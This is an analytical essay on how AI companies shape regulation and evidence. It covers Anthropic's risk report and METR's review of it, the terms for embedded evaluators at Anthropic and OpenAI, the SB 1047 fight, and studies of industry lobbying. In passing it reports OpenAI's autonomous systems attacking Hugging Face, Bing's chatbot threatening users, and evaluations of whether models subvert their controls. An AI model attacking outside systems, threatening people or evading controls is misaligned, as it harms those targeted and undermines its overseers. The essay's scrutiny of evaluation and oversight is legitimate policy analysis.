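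In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was a factor just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

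If the central estimate was right, Anthropic's public statement was literally true, but it left out how close the number was to 2 and how unsure the company was. The regrouped chromium results also misled without a false number. But the chromium makers kept their fuller results from OSHA, while Anthropic gave its fuller account to an outside group that could publish the discrepancy and did so in November.

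### Who decides what evaluators see and publish

Epidemiologists can study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, but outside researchers need an AI company's permission to study a model it has not released. For years companies mostly invited outsiders to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which itself tests AI models, points to an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The problem had arisen much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

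In September 2026, after that incident, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out its terms. Six METR staff received such access, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The company says it cannot simply publish the evidence because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

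OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms vary a good deal.

| Agreement | Company's power over the report | What the evaluator has told or may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, earlier terms | Could veto it or redact any part | That Anthropic made no redactions |
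| METR at Anthropic, new terms | No veto, but can redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Can request redaction of non-public information, and bars results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions |

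Under Michaels and colleagues' disclosure test, researchers must be able to publish without the sponsor's consent, and the company must have handed over all its relevant data. The earlier METR agreement fails the first condition. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who worked under it, disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have stopped publication. They also reported that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. Even if a company never uses its veto, readers have to trust that the veto didn't discourage researchers from including anything.

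In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought a staff survey that Anthropic relied on was too small, and its questions too coarse, to provide much evidence about risk. A firm hired for product defense would be unlikely to write this about its client.

The new terms give outside researchers more freedom to share conclusions than evidence. METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching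 them. By METR's account, the company could redact any non-public information, which is a fairly broad power. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is believable. If AI is speeding up AI research, a description of how would help competitors, and faster competitors are part of what worries Anthropic's critics. But a company that only wanted to protect its business would give the same reason. METR reduced the problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote, however, that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check which one is best. In the chromium case, several teams reanalyzed the EPA's data and OSHA could compare their answers, whereas only METR and Anthropic can examine the redacted evidence here.

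Even with the redactions, the result was not reassuring. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the report appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but it may well attract investors. It is therefore hard to say which finding the company would have preferred, whereas a chromium maker plainly wanted a finding that its product was safe.

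### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Donations fund METR, which accepts no payment for its evaluations. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so its survival would not depend on any one company's fee. But AI companies provide METR with access to models and with tokens, the units by which they measure model use. METR uses the access and tokens for both research and evaluations, so some operational dependence is hard to avoid.

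In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The revocable authority is the more serious problem. Social ties, like funding, are grounds for suspicion, but METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that they have not silenced it. METR's access, however, lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. OSHA could not demand the chromium industry's study, and METR is in an even weaker position because it isn't a regulator and cannot set a limit.

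Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on private judgment at all. Auditors can verify a company's accounts because accounting has agreed standards, but no such standards exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that people cannot develop them if the evidence stays hidden. This objection applies even if every evaluator is fully independent.

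Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would not learn if the internal model behaved worse than the released ones. This arrangement clearly fails the first question of the disclosure test.

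Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused. The rule keeps rumors out of a report, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a true account that nobody can prove from documents.

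Apollo's staff also need to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

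Goodfire's role is closer to ordinary consulting. Its researchers will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff make the models safer, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. But Goodfire's task is to find faults so that OpenAI can fix them, while the consultants Michaels describes worked to persuade regulators or juries that faults in their clients' products were unproven.

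## Does AI lobbying depend on doubt about harm?

AI lobbying depends less on doubt about harm than tobacco or chromium lobbying did. Some opponents of AI laws argue that the harm is unproven, but press coverage more often reports the arguments that regulation slows innovation and burdens companies. The industry also spends money on elections, which can work regardless of the scientific evidence. Several AI companies publish evidence that their own products could be dangerous, and some critics accuse them of exaggerating the danger.

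### The fight over SB 1047

The clearest argument from doubt came in the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made the largest AI companies document and review the safety of their most advanced models. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* reports that large parts of the tech industry fought even these narrow requirements. The bill's supporters wanted to prevent future catastrophes, such as mass casualties from weapons made with AI's help. California congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues objected in an open letter that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

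Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, compare this with earlier campaigns for delay. They print three passages with the subject blacked out and ask readers to guess which is about AI. The AI passage comes from Lofgren's letter. The other two come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco and a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who thought climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

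The similarity between the passages proves little, because a person who sincerely thinks a risk is unproven will say much the same as a person paid to say so. The tobacco companies were dishonest because they disputed the harm of smoking after their own research had confirmed it. Casper and colleagues cite no document showing similar knowledge among the opponents of SB 1047.

In 2024, seventeen scholars published an article calling for evidence-based AI policy, the position that binding AI rules should wait for, or rest on, a high standard of evidence about the risks. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the authors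 or the organizations.

The complaint is fair, since readers might well judge the article differently if they knew that a Meta executive had helped write it. But the complaint does not show that any company paid for the article or influenced its text. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based AI policy as one group.

### Can waiting for evidence prevent its collection?

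Casper and colleagues' main argument would hold even if every author had disclosed everything. They think the existing evidence about AI is skewed, so a government that waits for evidence before acting will miss some risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

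Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler biases in how it describes people often survive the training. There is no direct evidence of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.

Companies may even have a reason not to create evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in a later lawsuit. If the law does not require a company to record dangers, its lawyers may prefer that nobody does. If a regulator then asks for proof, it is asking for evidence the company has avoided producing.

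Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

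They list fifteen such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government institute that studies AI.

If AI Now's description is right, SB 1047 was mostly process regulation, and a lack of evidence was a poor reason to oppose it. OpenAI evidently expected a heavier burden, since it warned that the bill might slow progress. Casper and colleagues' argument is weakest on the size of this burden. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI, but they don't estimate the burden of that paperwork, and their opponents dispute the size of those dangers.

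Some people have no obvious commercial reason to ask for more evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. Narayanan also co-wrote the 2024 article, and Casper and colleagues do not list him among its authors with undisclosed ties.

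Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should not create new rules for AI until they understand its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. He has an interest in the outcome, but his request is reasonable. If a search engine already gives a criminal the same instructions that an AI model would, a rule that covers only AI will not prevent much.

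### California's report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) argues that governments need not wait for observed harm. It counts historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, and points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. Its standard of evidence is much broader than the one in Lofgren's letter.

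The report also helps show where doubt is reasonable. It relies on an international review by 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The review found clear evidence that AI already causes harm through scams, fake intimate images, bias and privacy violations. It found the evidence unclear but growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control over AI. Some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within a few months.

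Lofgren was writing about catastrophic risks, which an honest expert could have called unproven in 2024. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University center, said there "hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". But the international review found clear evidence of bias, so Helberg's doubt looks more like the tobacco industry's.

Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco and oil as case studies. Before the United States first required a warning on cigarette packs in 1966, tobacco companies lobbied for a single mild line. They also fought a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's researchers later modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called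 such projections uncertain.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should require AI companies to publish what they know about their models' risks, and that outsiders should be able to check it. They say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies. They note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, though it remains to be seen whether the companies will live up to them.

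This use of the analogy is more cautious than most and easier to defend, because it doesn't require proof of bad intent. When a company knows far more about its product than its regulator does, the regulator cannot tell whether the company is honest unless the company discloses what it knows.

The report also makes it harder to dismiss calls for evidence as stalling. Five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors worked on it, helping to make the case for transparency requirements for AI companies. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, were on Casper and colleagues' list of authors with undisclosed ties. However, the report's opening page lists both under Stanford alone, so that page still doesn't disclose their company ties.

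### Two counts of industry influence

Judging how common the argument from doubt is requires counts rather than individual quotations. Two studies from 2026 counted what the industry says and does, one in news coverage and the other in comments to federal agencies.

The first is about regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that can contribute to capture, from lobbying and political donations to playing down risks. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, taking 25 from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

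They found 249 instances and recorded the arguments that people in the articles used to justify such conduct. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 percent of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent. Appeals to competitiveness appeared in 12 percent. None of the eleven recurring arguments was that evidence of harm is lacking. The closest was that technology should mature before governments regulate it, which could serve the same purpose.

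Two team members labeled each article independently. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They settled the differences together, but another team might well have arrived at a different total. The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum and 3 percent of those from Reuters. The innovation argument appeared in 24 percent of the forum articles and 13 percent of the Reuters articles, so the combined figure of 16 percent depends partly on how many articles the researchers took from each source.

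Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure whether any of the 249 instances they recorded changed a rule. Their list also includes breaking or misreading existing laws, which may be wrong without giving a company influence over its regulator. The instances therefore cannot all be counted as captured decisions. The list of arguments is still useful evidence about rhetoric, because the team looked for tactics like those of the tobacco industry and mostly found complaints about cost and competition.

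The second study examined public comments on proposed US rules, where product defense work would be likely to appear. Agencies normally have to invite comments before they issue a rule, and anyone can submit studies. In the chromium case, the industry used this procedure to submit its critiques to OSHA. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

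Businesses cited fewer sources than every other type of organization. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.40 times as many sources as businesses (95 percent interval 1.74 to 3.32), and civil society groups cited 2.32 times as many (1.83 to 2.95). Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. About half of the business comments cited the company's own material, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Thirty-eight commenters, only ten of them businesses, accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations.

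These results count against the idea that AI companies are flooding agencies with industry science. Trade associations don't seem to be doing it for them either. Michaels found that associations often hire the consultants, but here they did not cite significantly more research articles than businesses did. They cited 1.67 times as many sources overall, and the extra sources were mainly laws, government documents and websites.

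However, Tran and colleagues' method could miss some product defense work. They counted a self-citation only if one of the source's authors belonged to the commenter's organization, so a study that a company had paid a consultant to write would look independent. They also left out supplementary attachments such as research papers, and a company might submit a commissioned report as an attachment.

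The study also cannot show what happens outside the public record. Executives can lobby officials in private without citing research, and a company that submits a thin comment may have put its effort elsewhere. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, and that they do not know how the citations affected regulators.

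### Do companies exaggerate the danger?

Some critics argue nearly the opposite of Casper and colleagues. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that tobacco companies cast doubt on present harm, while AI executives distract from it by warning that their systems could one day wipe out civilization. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new language models, but none of them paused. European lawmakers were then negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with documented problems such as discrimination. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and praised American companies' voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken the Act.

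Kayser-Bril infers the motive from this sequence and has no document to prove it. He suggests that the executives probably did not plan the strategy together but noticed that the message worked. His account also has trouble explaining why much of the industry fought SB 1047, a bill motivated by fear of future catastrophe. Warning people about a danger is a risky way to avoid regulation, because the warning may persuade them to regulate. The warnings also come from people other than executives, as the review led by Bengio shows.

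He also notes that the same industry still uses the older method. In March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. That case concerned social media, and the plaintiffs had the burden of proof.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety techniques can steer governments toward voluntary standards even when the techniques work and no one has exaggerated. Their main example is evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. In its response to SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that the "nascency" of the science of evaluations was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that it should help these nascent tests mature.

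A company that argues this way can accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose a detailed law. It questions whether anyone knows how to measure the danger well enough to write good rules. This doubt may be justified, and the California report also describes evaluations as immature. But the doubt favors the companies, because they run many of the tests and become the experts whom lawmakers consult. Yew and Judge show how the argument can benefit companies, but they do not show that companies make it insincerely.

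The best reply to both charges is that AI companies have published evidence of risks from their own products. Bommasani and colleagues list several examples from the months after the SB 1047 veto. In February 2025, OpenAI rated its latest system a medium risk for helping with weapons of mass destruction, aiding cyberattacks and acting without human oversight. In April, it reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

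These publications are very different from the tobacco companies' treatment of their own research. They also count against Kayser-Bril's claim that the warnings rely more on films than on facts. They do not prove that the AI companies are candid, because the companies choose the tests and the wording. METR concluded that Anthropic's public report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. A warning can also serve as advertising, since a model that could help a novice with advanced biology sounds impressive to a drug company.

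### Influence that needs no doubt

Much of the AI industry's influence depends little on what anyone believes about risk. In August 2025, according to a New York Times report that Birhane and colleagues cite, Silicon Valley pledged $200 million to new super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, who said they aimed to promote policies friendly to the industry. The pledges came more than a year before the 2026 midterm elections, so they do not show what the committees finally spent. Musk had earlier given $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump in 2024, though he also owns car and rocket businesses with a stake in federal policy.

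A legislator who fears a well-funded election opponent may vote against an AI bill without hearing anything about evidence. Companies can also hire former officials, who can offer contacts and knowledge of government without disputing a study. Birhane and colleagues cite Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI company Mistral. Meta ran a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign that presented data centers as good for farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico.

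AI lobbying probably differs from Michaels's cases partly because of where the decisions are made. OSHA needed evidence to tighten a limit, so companies had a reason to pay for research that weakened that evidence. Many of the main fights over AI in the United States have been about whether legislatures should pass a law at all. Legislators can reject a bill because it might cost jobs or help China, without having to show that their reasons are sound. If a law later requires an agency to prove that a particular model is dangerous before restricting it, AI companies will have a stronger reason to pay for research that casts doubt on the danger.
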